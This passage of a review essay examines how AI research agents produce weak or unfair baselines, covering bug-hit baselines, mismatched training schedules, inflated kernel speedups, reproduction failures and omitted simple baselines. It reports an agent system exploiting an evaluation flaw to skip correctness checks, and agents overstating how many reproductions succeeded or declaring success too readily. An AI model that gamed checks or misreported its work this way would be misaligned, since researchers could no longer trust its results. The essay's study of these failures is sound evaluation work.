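Fixing only the averaging raised the baseline's mean score on six benchmarks from 48.3 to 49.1, fixing only the optimizer bug raised it to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. The baseline scored 53.8 in a separately written library, which is good evidence that the repaired code was right. The mixed methods didn't use DeepSpeed, so its bug lowered only the baseline's scores.

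With the bugs fixed, the standard method averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 53.2 for the best published mixed method. On Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model from Meta, it scored 43.7 and the best mixed method scored 21.5. Limozin and colleagues also reran two of the mixed methods, once each, and got lower averages than the published ones where both were available. The 3.8-point lead doesn't depend on those reruns, because it is measured against a published score. On tests outside mathematics, one mixed method still scored higher than the standard method, 62.5 to 59.9.

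The optimizer bug shifted the training loss and made the gradients, which the optimizer uses to update the weights, look much smaller than in a correct run. A researcher would need a correct run for comparison to recognise either sign. Earlier papers reported another likely symptom without identifying the cause. Llama couldn't follow the full instructions used for Qwen, so those papers used simpler ones. After correct fine-tuning, Llama followed the full instructions without difficulty.

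People ran those experiments, but an agent that installs the same library versions will get the same weak baseline. Reading its own script wouldn't help the agent much, because the mistake is in code that the script imports.

Ordinary settings caused a similar shortfall in one of these comparisons. The SRFT paper, which introduced the mixed method with the 53.2 average, fine-tuned its baseline with a tenth of the learning rate and twice the batch size that the other papers used. When Limozin and colleagues repeated that setup, the baseline scored 48.3. With the other papers' settings it scored 53.8, which reduced SRFT's margin over fine-tuning from 7.6 points to 2.1.

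### Short schedules and settings from a smaller problem

Settings that were right for one experiment can be wrong for the next. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) let one agent design an image classifier for about ten weeks. The agent tested roughly a hundred ideas, one at a time. Like Karpathy's agent, it used the best version so far as the baseline for each new idea.

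The agent began with CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, and a model of about 6 million parameters. It then moved to CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, and a model of 22 million. It carried its settings over without checking them, and three of its earlier decisions turned out to be wrong at the new scale:

| Setting | Effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy | Effect on CIFAR-100 accuracy |
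|---|---|---|
| Blending pairs of training images (mixup) | −0.68 | +0.77 |
| Softening the training labels | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| Removing drop-path, which randomly skips parts of the network in training | +0.46 | −0.60 |

If the three effects are additive, the inherited settings lowered the larger model's score by about 1.7 points. The agent ran each experiment with only one random seed, so the smallest differences may be noise. The dataset and the model also changed together, so it is impossible to tell which one reversed the effects.

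The agent retuned these settings only after the researchers told it to. Here the weak baseline was the agent's own earlier model, but carrying over a rival method's settings would weaken that baseline in the same way. The comparison would be worse if the agent then retuned only its own method. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest recording the dataset and model size for which each setting worked, and retesting the most important settings when either changes.

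The same project shows how much a short training schedule can lower a model's score. On ImageNet-1K, a much larger image collection, the agent's starting model scored 77.65% after 100 passes through the data and 79.00% after 300. The best of the agent's 18 ideas at this scale improved the 100-pass score by 0.26 points. If the agent had trained a new method for 300 passes and the baseline for 100, an idea with no effect could have appeared to add 1.35 points, about five times the best idea's gain.

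### What a kernel's speedup is measured against

Agents also write kernels, small programs that perform an operation such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. The reported result is usually a speedup, the reference code's running time divided by the kernel's, so slow reference code makes the kernel look better.

The usual reference is PyTorch, the most common machine-learning library, in one of two modes. Plain PyTorch runs each operation in turn and often stores the intermediate results in memory. Compiled PyTorch can merge several operations and avoid much of that traffic. For some operations there is also a stricter reference, Nvidia's own hand-tuned libraries, such as cuBLAS for linear algebra and cuDNN for neural networks. (Plain PyTorch already calls these for many individual operations, so merging operations is often the easiest way to beat it.)

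Suppose a sequence of operations takes 12 milliseconds in plain PyTorch, 6 when compiled and 5 with an agent's kernel. The kernel is 2.4 times as fast as plain PyTorch but only 1.2 times as fast as compiled PyTorch. Both numbers are correct, but a user who could have compiled the code by adding one line gets only the 1.2 times speedup from the kernel.

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent system that converts PyTorch code into kernels and optimises them. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reported that the company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over plain PyTorch, but outside analysts couldn't reproduce them. Sakana then admitted that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code. The newsletter Import AI (2025) explained that the flaw let the system skip the correctness check in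 some cases.

That flaw lets a broken kernel count as a fast one, which is a different problem from a weak baseline. But the tests, which came from KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 PyTorch tasks, also had slow references. A later paper from Sakana, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun et al., 2025), reviewed 200 of those tasks and listed 88 as compromised. For 74 of the 88, the reasons included inefficient or redundant reference code. With a newer version of Sakana's system, the average speedup was 3.13x on all 200 tasks and 1.49x without the compromised ones.

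One task multiplies a diagonal matrix, whose entries are zero except along the diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. This only requires multiplying each row of the ordinary matrix by one number, but the PyTorch reference didn't use that shortcut. The agent's kernel did, and ran 51 times as fast. The same shortcut takes one line of PyTorch, so most of the speedup probably comes from the weak baseline.

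Another kernel was 124 times as fast as its reference because the task applied softmax to a list with only one number. Softmax turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1, so the result was always 1, and the kernel hard-coded it. A faster reference would reduce this speedup, but the task would still be a poor test because its output hardly depends on its input.

The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 therefore reflects several other faults as well as slow references. It also depends on the judgement of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Lange and colleagues used to decide which references were inefficient. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had earlier counted only about 40 problematic tasks in KernelBench. Stricter filtering removes more of the large speedups, perhaps including some that an expert would accept.

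Lange and colleagues built a replacement benchmark that tests each kernel on several inputs and covers more realistic tasks. Their system reached speedups of up to 2.5x on it. The baseline is still plain PyTorch, so the speedup over compiled code would be smaller wherever compiling helps. The system's models are now old, but better ones wouldn't fix the references and would probably find more of the wasted work in them, making the reported speedups larger.

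### Whether agents can reproduce a baseline

A baseline's score is only useful if it comes from the same experiment as the new method's. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) describe an early failure in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They asked the 2024 version of The AI Scientist, running on GPT-4o, to test e-fold cross-validation, a way of saving energy when evaluating recommender systems. The usual procedure, k-fold cross-validation, splits the data into k parts and trains the model k times, each time holding back a different part for testing. E-fold is meant to use fewer rounds.

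The AI Scientist planned to test e-fold with 2, 3, 4 and 5 rounds but left the number at 2 throughout. It also failed to rerun the k-fold baseline, and e-fold appeared to outperform k-fold. Beel and colleagues point out that this can't be right, because e-fold is designed to save energy and can at best match k-fold's performance. The impossible result was a sign that the experiment was faulty, but the system wrote its paper anyway, and its automated reviewer missed the most serious faults in this paper and the others the system produced.

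Current agents are much better than GPT-4o at running code, but they still have difficulty reproducing published results. *RECLAIM* gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, it chose one result in advance, set a tolerance and provided enough computing time. The best agent in each group of papers reproduced 41% of the results when the original authors had released code, data and trained models, 27% when it had to train the model itself, and 15% when there was no code. Across all 400 attempts, the agents succeeded 73 times.

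In 76 other attempts, the agent followed the right procedure but its result fell short of the required score. If one of these runs had served as a baseline in a new experiment, the reported gain would have been too large. Some of these misses may come from random variation or errors in the papers, but nobody had people repeat the experiments on the same machines to check.

The most common mistake, made in 63 attempts, was writing the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 46 attempts the agent ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong released file or model. An agent that uses the original authors' release can still have a wrong setting. For seven papers, the released documentation or configuration file contradicted the paper.

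The failed attempts used only 29% of their allowed computing time on average, so lack of time wasn't the main problem. Most of the successful attempts, 58 of 73, ran the original authors' main program, compared with only 160 of the 299 failed attempts that had a detailed record. When successful agents had to rebuild a method, they first checked a component against a figure in the paper, which is a small version of the reproduction check.

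The agents were poor judges of their own success. They claimed 128 reproductions, while the auditor, a language model with access to the logs, confirmed 73. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, claimed 43 when only 10 of its runs had succeeded. The strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, claimed only 19, while the auditor confirmed 27.

These rates probably understate what the best agents can do, because the researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money. Each agent also tried each paper only once. On an older benchmark that includes only papers whose code already runs, recent models succeed almost every time. But an agent doing its own research doesn't get a list of papers whose code is known to work, or a target score unless it looks one up.

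*AI4AI-Bench* reruns the original code as the baseline, and 124 of 290 attempts to improve that code ended up worse than the original. If the agents had rebuilt the baseline themselves and got it slightly wrong, some of those attempts would have looked like improvements.

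## Simple methods left out of the comparison

A results table can omit the most informative baseline even if every method in it is recent, well tuned and correctly configured. A simple baseline tests whether a new method's extra complexity improves results. If a linear model scores as high as a neural network with ten special components, the network may be unnecessary even if every component works as described.

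The right simple method depends on what else could explain a high score:

| Simple baseline | What it does | What a clear win over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the average or the commonest class | Gives every input the same answer | The score is high only because most answers are alike |
| Repeating the last value | Forecasts that nothing will change | The quantity changes so slowly that any forecast looks good |
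| Linear model | Adds up the inputs, each with its own weight | A weighted sum would have been enough |
| Random search | Tries configurations without learning from the results | The gain came only from the number of tries |
| Majority vote | Asks a model the same question several times and takes the commonest answer | The gain came only from extra calls to the model |
| Standard settings | Runs no experiments at all | The experiments added nothing |

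These inferences hold only if random search gets as many tries as the new method and majority vote gets as many calls to the model.

Ellington and colleagues measure how much of a deep-learning method's advantage a simpler model can reach:

simple baseline strength = (simple model − trivial predictor) / (deep-learning method − trivial predictor)

Suppose always answering "pigeon" scores 90%, a linear model scores 94% and a neural network scores 95%. The linear model then has a strength of 0.8, because it gains four of the five percentage points that the network gains over the constant answer.

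Claude Opus 5 built a baseline for each of 36 prediction tasks taken from papers in the *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* journal families. The median strength was 0.955, and on 12 tasks the baseline matched or beat the published deep-learning score. The baselines were simple more in the effort they took than in the models they used. Each attempt was one script that ran for at most 30 minutes without a graphics processor, but about 30% of the scored scripts used a neural-network library. On six tasks the strength was below 0.5, so the added complexity of deep learning seems justified there.

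### Random sampling against code evolution

In a code-evolution system, a language model rewrites programs, the system scores them, and some of the better ones go back into the model's prompt for the next round. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used this approach to improve several mathematical bounds, and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system of the same kind. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, point out that such systems have many parts and that their human developers typically hadn't compared them with simpler methods.

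The first of their two baselines is independent random sampling:

1. Give the language model a description of the problem and ask for a program that solves it.
2. Repeat with the same prompt, about 2,000 times for a mathematical problem.
3. Run every program and keep the best result.

The second, sequential conditioned sampling, lets the model see some earlier work:

1. Generate 20 programs from the original prompt and run them.
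2. For each new program, pick three at random from those in the last batch that ran without errors, and add them and their scores to the prompt.
3. Generate 20 new programs this way, and continue until there have been ten batches.
4. Start again from scratch, up to six times in all, and keep the best result.

Neither baseline favours high-scoring programs when choosing which ones to build on. The first has no settings of its own and the second has three, whereas ShinkaEvolve has tens.

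Gideoni and colleagues compared the methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, spending $20 on each method for each problem. All methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and sequential sampling did so on six. Two problems were exact ties between all three methods, which leaves these results:

| Baseline | Better than ShinkaEvolve | Equal | Worse |
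|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Sequential sampling | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Independent sampling was therefore somewhat weaker than ShinkaEvolve, and sequential sampling was about level with it. The comparison can't be much more precise because Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. The baselines' win on one problem, fitting as many spheres as possible around a central sphere in 11 dimensions, also means little. Both baselines fitted 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve fitted 402, but mathematicians already knew an arrangement of 592.

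The comparison doesn't seem biased against ShinkaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues adjusted its settings because it wasn't competitive at the defaults, and they barely tuned their own baselines. Risi, a co-author, works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, and one of ShinkaEvolve's developers helped with the runs.

### Hints and problem statements

Part of a system's apparent strength can come from its prompt. One of the nine problems is to pack 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt includes the best known sum and hints such as placing larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three runs with a prompt that just stated the problem.

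Six runs are too few to establish the size of the effect. Even if the hints made no difference, four successes would be split this way by chance one time in five. But the result shows why it is hard to interpret a comparison between a system with hints and a baseline without them. Giving both methods the same hints doesn't always fix this, because both baselines did slightly worse with ShinkaEvolve's prompt than with the plain one. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to prevent that system's typical mistakes.

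How people state a problem can matter more than the hints or the search. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three other methods improved the previous bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482 for the same $20.

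The baselines also did well outside mathematics. On ten problems that call for fast approximate solutions, such as hard scheduling or routing tasks, both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling beat the agent system AIDE on six, but independent sampling beat it on only two. Gideoni and colleagues had to add a debugging step for the competitions because programs almost never ran at the first attempt. They claim only that at least one of the two baselines was competitive in every area, not that random sampling always is.

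They suggest two reasons developers had overlooked such baselines. A paper that presents both a search method and a discovery can make the method look necessary for the discovery. Researchers also reuse published results without rerunning them under the same conditions, so they can mistake the effect of a better prompt for that of a better search.

### Majority vote against designed scaffolds

Some systems search for scaffolds, which are procedures for calling a language model several times, instead of mathematical bounds. They write candidate scaffolds, test them on a set of questions, and keep the one with the highest score. Gideoni and colleagues tried this on the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and let each scaffold call GPT-4.1 nano up to ten times per question. They compared a plain majority vote over five or ten answers with the scaffolds found by ShinkaEvolve,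 by ADAS (an earlier system), and by their own independent sampling.

Every searched scaffold, including the one found by independent sampling, scored lower than majority vote on the test questions. The searched scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the 2024 questions used for selection and the 2025 test questions. Majority vote's accuracy fell by about 5 points, so the newer questions were probably harder, but that explains only part of the scaffolds' drop.

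Most of the rest comes from choosing from many scaffolds one that scored well by luck. Each search scored dozens of scaffolds on 30 questions, asked three times each, and the same scaffold's score can vary quite a bit between runs of such a small test. When Gideoni and colleagues ran the winning scaffolds ten times, the scaffolds were less accurate on the questions used to select them than first reported, and ShinkaEvolve's scaffold was no better than the one from independent sampling.

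They then retested the most promising scaffolds more thoroughly before choosing one. With this change, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers, a method that takes a few lines of code and needs no search.

### Classical search against agents that tune

Karpathy did not compare his two-day autoresearch run with a conventional search on the same code. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, supplied much of that comparison. They gave nine methods the same starting code and 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor, and ran each method three times.

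Three of the methods were well-established optimisers. TPE models which settings occur in good and bad runs and proposes more like the good ones. SMAC fits decision trees that predict a configuration's score. CMA-ES samples configurations from a probability distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution based on the results. These three and random search could change only 14 hyperparameters. One agent had the same restriction, while another could rewrite the training code freely.

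The main results, in bits per byte (lower is better), were:

| Method | Mean of the best scores from three runs |
|---|---|
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 |
| TPE | 0.9768 |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| SMAC | 0.9778 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Agent limited to 14 hyperparameters, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 |
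| Starting code | about 0.991 |

All three classical optimisers beat both Qwen agents. The result for Opus is closer than the paper's conclusion implies. TPE's lead of 0.0002 over the Opus agent is far smaller than the variation between runs, and the Opus agent's average was slightly better than those of SMAC and CMA-ES. The result is best read as a tie between a strong agent of early 2026 and optimisers that cost almost nothing to run. The agents were helped by the fact that the 24 hours didn't include the time the language models spent thinking. Newer models may well do better.

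The restricted agent did worse than random search. It changed its settings very little from one try to the next and settled early in one small region. Random search ran out of memory on 56% of its tries, compared with 1% for the restricted agent, but it sampled widely enough to find a better configuration.

In Centaur, a hybrid method from Ferreira and colleagues, CMA-ES proposes every configuration. On 30% of the tries, a language model receives the proposal, the current state of the search and the recent results, and may replace the proposal with its own. The model nearly always does so, and CMA-ES updates on the result either way. Even a model with only 0.8 billion parameters brought the average score to 0.9766. When the 27-billion-parameter model handled 80% of the tries, the score worsened to 0.9902, so the language model was useful here only when it handled a minority of the tries.

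The hybrid beats TPE by a negligible margin with the Qwen models and by a clearer one with Opus. Much of its advantage over plain CMA-ES is consistency, since the best of the three plain runs reached 0.9741.

In other work, agents have matched classical search with fewer tries. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, Yitao Li (2026) let Claude Opus 4.6 choose the settings for fine-tuning a small language model to judge film reviews. The agent averaged 92.4% accuracy after about nine training runs, while TPE reached 92.2% after 20. On an image-classification task, though, 30 rounds of random search scored 85.5% and the agent averaged 85.2%. The agent comes out ahead only if its best of three runs, at 85.8%, is reported instead of its average. It did use far fewer tries than random search, and none of them failed badly, while 60% of the random ones did.

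Yitao Li also tested whether an agent benefits from a more elaborate search procedure. Simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a dead end, did no better than accepting only improvements and needed more evaluations.

### Ten thousand experiments on dashcam video

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Xiaoyi Li, 2026) seems to contradict Ferreira and colleagues. Over 27 days, two agents running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video. The choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores and hyperparameters only 6%. Xiaoyi Li takes this as evidence that the agents did real architecture search, which ordinary tuning tools can't do.

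The 94% of variation explained by architecture mostly reflects the options available rather than the agents' behavior. One of the six backbones, V-JEPA 2, was built for video and did far better than the others. Architecture would explain much of the variation in any search that mixed good and bad backbones. In the same study, Xiaoyi Li trained 31 randomly chosen configurations on a second collision dataset without an agent, and architecture explained 75% of the variation. The 94% also depends on how often the agents tried each combination, and it falls to 50% when every combination counts equally.

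The comparison with random search is better evidence for the agents. After 50 experiments, the agents' best average precision (a score that rewards ranking real collisions above false alarms) was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search. After 100, the agents' best was still 0.985, and random search had reached 0.975.

But the agents had a head start, because the count begins after the last bug fix, when they had already completed about 7,500 experiments and could see a table of the best results. Bugs had spoiled many of those experiments, but the agents knew that V-JEPA 2 worked well. Random search had no earlier results to draw on, but it would pick V-JEPA 2 about once every six tries, whereas the agents spent their first ten days on backbones made for still images.

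The study also ran TPE, but only let it choose among configurations that the agents had already produced. That can't show whether TPE would have found equally good ones by itself. (It reached 0.987 after 50 picks from this pool, slightly ahead of the agents.)

The two studies are therefore consistent. Both found that agents can beat random search when they may change more than a short list of numbers. Only Ferreira and colleagues compared agents with a classical optimiser that started from the same point, and the optimiser did about as well. Their task had no choice like that between a video and a still-image backbone, where background knowledge could save an agent a lot of searching. An optimiser given the six backbones as a setting might also find the best one quickly, but nobody has run that experiment.

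### Unfamiliar problems

If an agent's advantage comes from what it already knows, that advantage should shrink on unusual problems. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues tested this in *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026). They took graphics-processor kernel tasks from KernelBench and made a second version with much smaller inputs. In one matrix multiplication, for example, the dimensions fell from the thousands to 128, 512 and 256.

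The classical method was MetaSchedule, a search tool that comes with the TVM compiler. It makes random changes to a kernel, predicts which variants will be fast, and times the most promising ones. At the benchmark's usual sizes, agents writing in TVM's own language did about as well as MetaSchedule. At the small sizes, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65% to 71% of cases, depending on the agent's model.

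In a related test, two models wrote kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language, for ten different input sizes. They used similar values for the parameters that control speed across these sizes, even when the prompt told them to consider the size. This made kernels up to 1.76 times slower than they could have been. An experiment that tested only standard sizes, or left out MetaSchedule, would not reveal this weakness.

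Redko and colleagues also had language models minimise functions they couldn't see, with 50 tries each. The models beat CMA-ES on an average of 82 of 100 made-up formulas, but only 40 of 100 problems based on physical systems and 13 of 48 standard test functions with five variables. The models tended to stay close to their best result so far, which works when good solutions are everywhere but fails when the best one is isolated. A simple baseline can therefore look weak or strong depending on which problems researchers pick.

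### A year of greenhouse experiments

*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) compared agents with two baselines on an even less familiar task. An agent runs four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year without knowing the site's crop variety or equipment. Each crop takes 180 days, so the agent has time for about two rounds. It then recommends one set of temperatures, lighting hours and other climate settings, and the simulator calculates the profit from those settings in years of weather the agent hasn't seen.

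The simplest baseline is a standard grower's setting, used without any experiments. Over 48 sites it earned 29.34 euros per square metre. Three low-cost language models earned between 28.02 and 29.62 after their year of experiments, and Bayesian optimisation earned 33.62.

Without the two baselines, Ding and Feng could have reported only that each model improved on its own first guess, by 1.27 to 2.65 euros. Comparison with the grower's setting shows that these improvements brought the models to roughly the result a grower would have started with.

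The comparison with Bayesian optimisation is less even, because the optimiser started from the grower's setting and used data from earlier simulated sites, while the models had neither. Ding and Feng say so, and note that the optimiser gained 4.28 euros over its starting point, more than any of the models gained over theirs. Models given the same start might close part of the gap, and stronger models might close more.

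The first two versions of the researchers' own optimiser were too weak. In a pilot study, the original version scored 7.30 euros below the grower's setting. This exposed a problem, because an optimiser should not do worse after a year of experiments than if it had run none, so they replaced it. The new version read some of its inputs in the wrong order, which lowered its score to 31.10. One model trailed this faulty version by a statistically insignificant 1.43 euros, and the gap grew to 3.99 euros after the fix.

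### Sparse autoencoders

An example from alignment research involves the sparse autoencoder, which translates a language model's internal activity into a long list of features, with only a few active at once. Researchers hope that each feature matches a recognisable concept, so that they can detect the concept inside the model or strengthen the feature to steer what the model writes.

Simpler tools can do both jobs. To steer a model, a user can just ask it to mention the concept. To detect a concept, a researcher can average the model's activity over texts that contain it and subtract the average over texts that don't:

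direction = mean activity with the concept − mean activity without it

New text that points strongly in this direction probably contains the concept.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering language models and detecting concepts in them, using two Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts for each task. Prompting was the best way to steer, followed by fine-tuning. Taking the difference between a model's average activations on text with and without a concept was among the best ways to detect it. Sparse autoencoders were well behind on both tasks. The simple detector had the advantage of learning from labelled examples of each concept, while the autoencoders had learned their features from unlabelled text.

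Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, removed that advantage by training classifiers, called probes, on the autoencoder's features with the same labels the other methods used. They imagined a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe and keeps the one with the best validation score. If the autoencoder helps, adding its probes to the ones tried should raise the test score of the one chosen.

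Adding autoencoder probes to a practitioner's set of five standard methods, including logistic regression, did not improve results. Each standard method was tried with ten hyperparameter values. Over 113 datasets with plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an autoencoder probe 14 times, and the addition would have slightly lowered the average test score. The result was the same with scarce or unbalanced data. With wrong labels or unfamiliar test data, logistic regression did better than autoencoder probes in a direct comparison.

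Autoencoders at first seemed useful to Kantamneni and colleagues for finding faulty datasets and for detecting concepts spread over several words. The researchers then improved their simple baselines, which gave similar results. If they had stopped earlier, they could have published an advantage for autoencoders that came from weak baselines.

The case against autoencoders may also rest partly on a poor setup. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that autoencoders came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, on AxBench when a supervised procedure selected and labelled the features. This suggests that Wu and colleagues understated what autoencoders can do. But prompting had beaten fine-tuning in the original benchmark, so the result doesn't show that autoencoders are better than prompting.

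### Omissions by agents themselves

There is little evidence on how often agents leave simple methods out of their experiments. The clearest case is the missing naive forecast in the building-energy study that Fei and colleagues examined, but they didn't count missing simple methods separately. Zhang and colleagues told their agents to include a simple baseline in every paper, but didn't report how many complied.

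Inability probably doesn't explain why agents leave out simple methods, at least for recent models on prediction tasks. Claude Opus 5 built strong baselines for Ellington and colleagues when that was all it was asked to do. An agent trying to make a new method succeed may not use that skill.

The dashcam experiments are a more ambiguous example. The search covered four families of network for combining the frames of a video, all of them elaborate. Among the runs with V-JEPA 2, the choice of network explained only 3.5% of the variation in scores, so a linear model on the averaged frames might have done nearly as well, but the study doesn't report that comparison. The agents weren't entirely responsible for the omission, because their instructions gave them a set of options. They did go beyond the original options once, when they joined the features of three backbones and tried more than 50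 versions of the result, the best of which came tenth.

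## Why agents set up weak comparisons

An agent may set up a weak baseline for several reasons, and lack of skill is only one of them. It may not know of a better baseline, or may lack the computing time to run it. It may also fall back on habits from its training data, misjudge what a fair comparison needs, or follow instructions that put the baseline last. Each explanation could be true of some runs, but the evidence supports some more than others.

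### Ignorance

An agent can't run a method that its literature search missed, which may be why ShapleyPipe was absent from the data-cleaning paper. But the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested left out newer methods named in their own related-work sections, so ignorance doesn't explain those omissions.

Papers often leave out details needed to run their methods, which is a good explanation for why agents misconfigure baselines. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) examined 8,921 requirements that experts had drawn up for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers, and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. An agent that rebuilds a baseline from the paper therefore has to guess many of the settings, and most wrong guesses will lower the score. Published code can fill some of the gaps, but only 15 of the 23 papers had any. Missing details do not, however, explain why an agent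 would run a baseline once and its own method fifty times.

### Computing time

Faster hardware didn't improve Codex's papers in ResearchArena, and agents with large budgets often leave much of the money unspent. In the two six-day projects described below, one agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 allowance for model calls and the other about 40%. The first declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again. *Automating ML for Science* reports that GPUs frequently sat idle during its runs, partly because agents ran experiments one after another when they could have run them in parallel.

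Some agents run out of money. When the researchers repeated one of the six-day projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for the paper. A baseline scheduled for the end of such a project might never run. But the agent had chosen how to divide the money, so a larger budget would help only if the agent also planned better.

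### Habits from training data

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to get from a research idea to a finished paper with little human help. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the ideas, hypotheses and plans, and judged the results. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote and ran the code and drafted the paper.

| Idea | Outcome | State of the comparison |
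|---|---|---|
| Cooperating with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi | Failed during execution | The agent kept returning to an unmaintained library |
| Planning in unpredictable environments | Failed at evaluation | The task was so easy that the new method and the baseline both scored almost perfectly |
| A new training objective for world models, which learn to predict an environment | Failed at evaluation | The baseline scored 95% below established results |
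| Detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) from inconsistent answers | Accepted by Agents4Science 2025 | Simple baselines beat the proposed method |

Trehan and Chopra identify six recurring failures by AI agents. The agents reverted to defaults from their training data, drifted towards simpler implementations when they ran into difficulty, and lost track of earlier decisions. They also declared success too readily, lacked knowledge of the field and designed poor experiments.

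The Hanabi project is the clearest example of an agent falling back on a default. The instructions told the agent to search for the most recent version of the library, but it skipped the search and installed the best-known one, which nobody maintains any more. Even after people told it to use an alternative, it would blame the replacement for unrelated errors and switch back. The agent had the right information, so ignorance can't explain this.

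A default also damaged the baseline in the world-model project, which was Dreamer, a 2020 method whose original code uses TensorFlow. The agent rewrote it in PyTorch, and the new version produced images 31 pixels across, then 79, instead of 64. It also passed rewards of zero to the part that learns how good each situation is, so that part learned nothing. The plan also weakened the baseline by training it on a fixed set of recorded frames, although Dreamer has to keep collecting new experience as it learns.

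The agent may also have switched to PyTorch because the prompt asked for modern machine-learning practices and PyTorch is the newer of the two libraries. If the agent had a habit, it was a preference for familiar tools, not for old or weak baselines. The rewrite did harm because it gave the agent many chances to make mistakes that the original code would have avoided.

The agent also made up its own hyperparameters when writing baseline code, ignoring the ones in the plan. This had little to do with training data. Trehan and Chopra attribute it to the difficulty of keeping track of a long project. In response, they put the settings in one file and mentioned that file in every prompt, but the agent still ignored some of its standing instructions.

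The four attempts show how things can go wrong, but they can't show how often, because Trehan and Chopra noted failures as they came up and didn't count them. All the models they used date from 2025. Trehan and Chopra also inferred the role of training data from the agents' behaviour, but an agent might choose a popular library simply because it expects fewer problems with it.

### Judgement

Dreamer scored 95% below its established results. A competent researcher would have stopped to repair it, but the agent went on to test its hypothesis. Another agent in the same pipeline later read the results and concluded that the comparison was invalid, so language models of that generation could recognise the problem when their task was to look for it.

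*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, provides the fullest evidence on agents' judgement. It introduced shadow evaluations, in which the researchers gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked people who had written that paper to grade the agent's work as conference reviewers. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had already spent months on the same question.

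They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first paper's question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its weights. The second's was how to raise an alarm when a model for tabular data, such as TabPFN, becomes less accurate on new, unlabeled data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 for model calls, separate GPU credits, and full web access.

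The agents handled the engineering without trouble. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote scripts that reproduced their results. The graders also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to the ones the graders had started with. But they rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1, the lowest possible mark.

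Both agents gave up on good ideas too early. The one working on personality had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches in small experiments, rejected all of them within fourteen hours, and then argued that no alarm based on the model's internal workings could beat a general-purpose one. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

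AI reviewers pointed out many of the same weaknesses while the agents were still working. In about fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own blind reviewer never recommended acceptance. The two agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither rethought the project. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

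Much of the criticism concerns serious faults in general rigour that even perfect baselines would not fix. The personality traits looked hand-picked, the training texts were few and home-made, and the main measure counted words typical of a trait after the model had been trained on text full of such words.

Three of the problems do concern baselines:

- The alarm paper reported beating two existing methods, Detectron and D3M, on artificially altered data. The agent had written its own version of D3M, although the task description named the method and its code was public. Its final self-review noted that beating a rewrite is weaker evidence than beating the released code. The agent also didn't compare the methods on naturally changed data, where its own alarm was only slightly better than chance.
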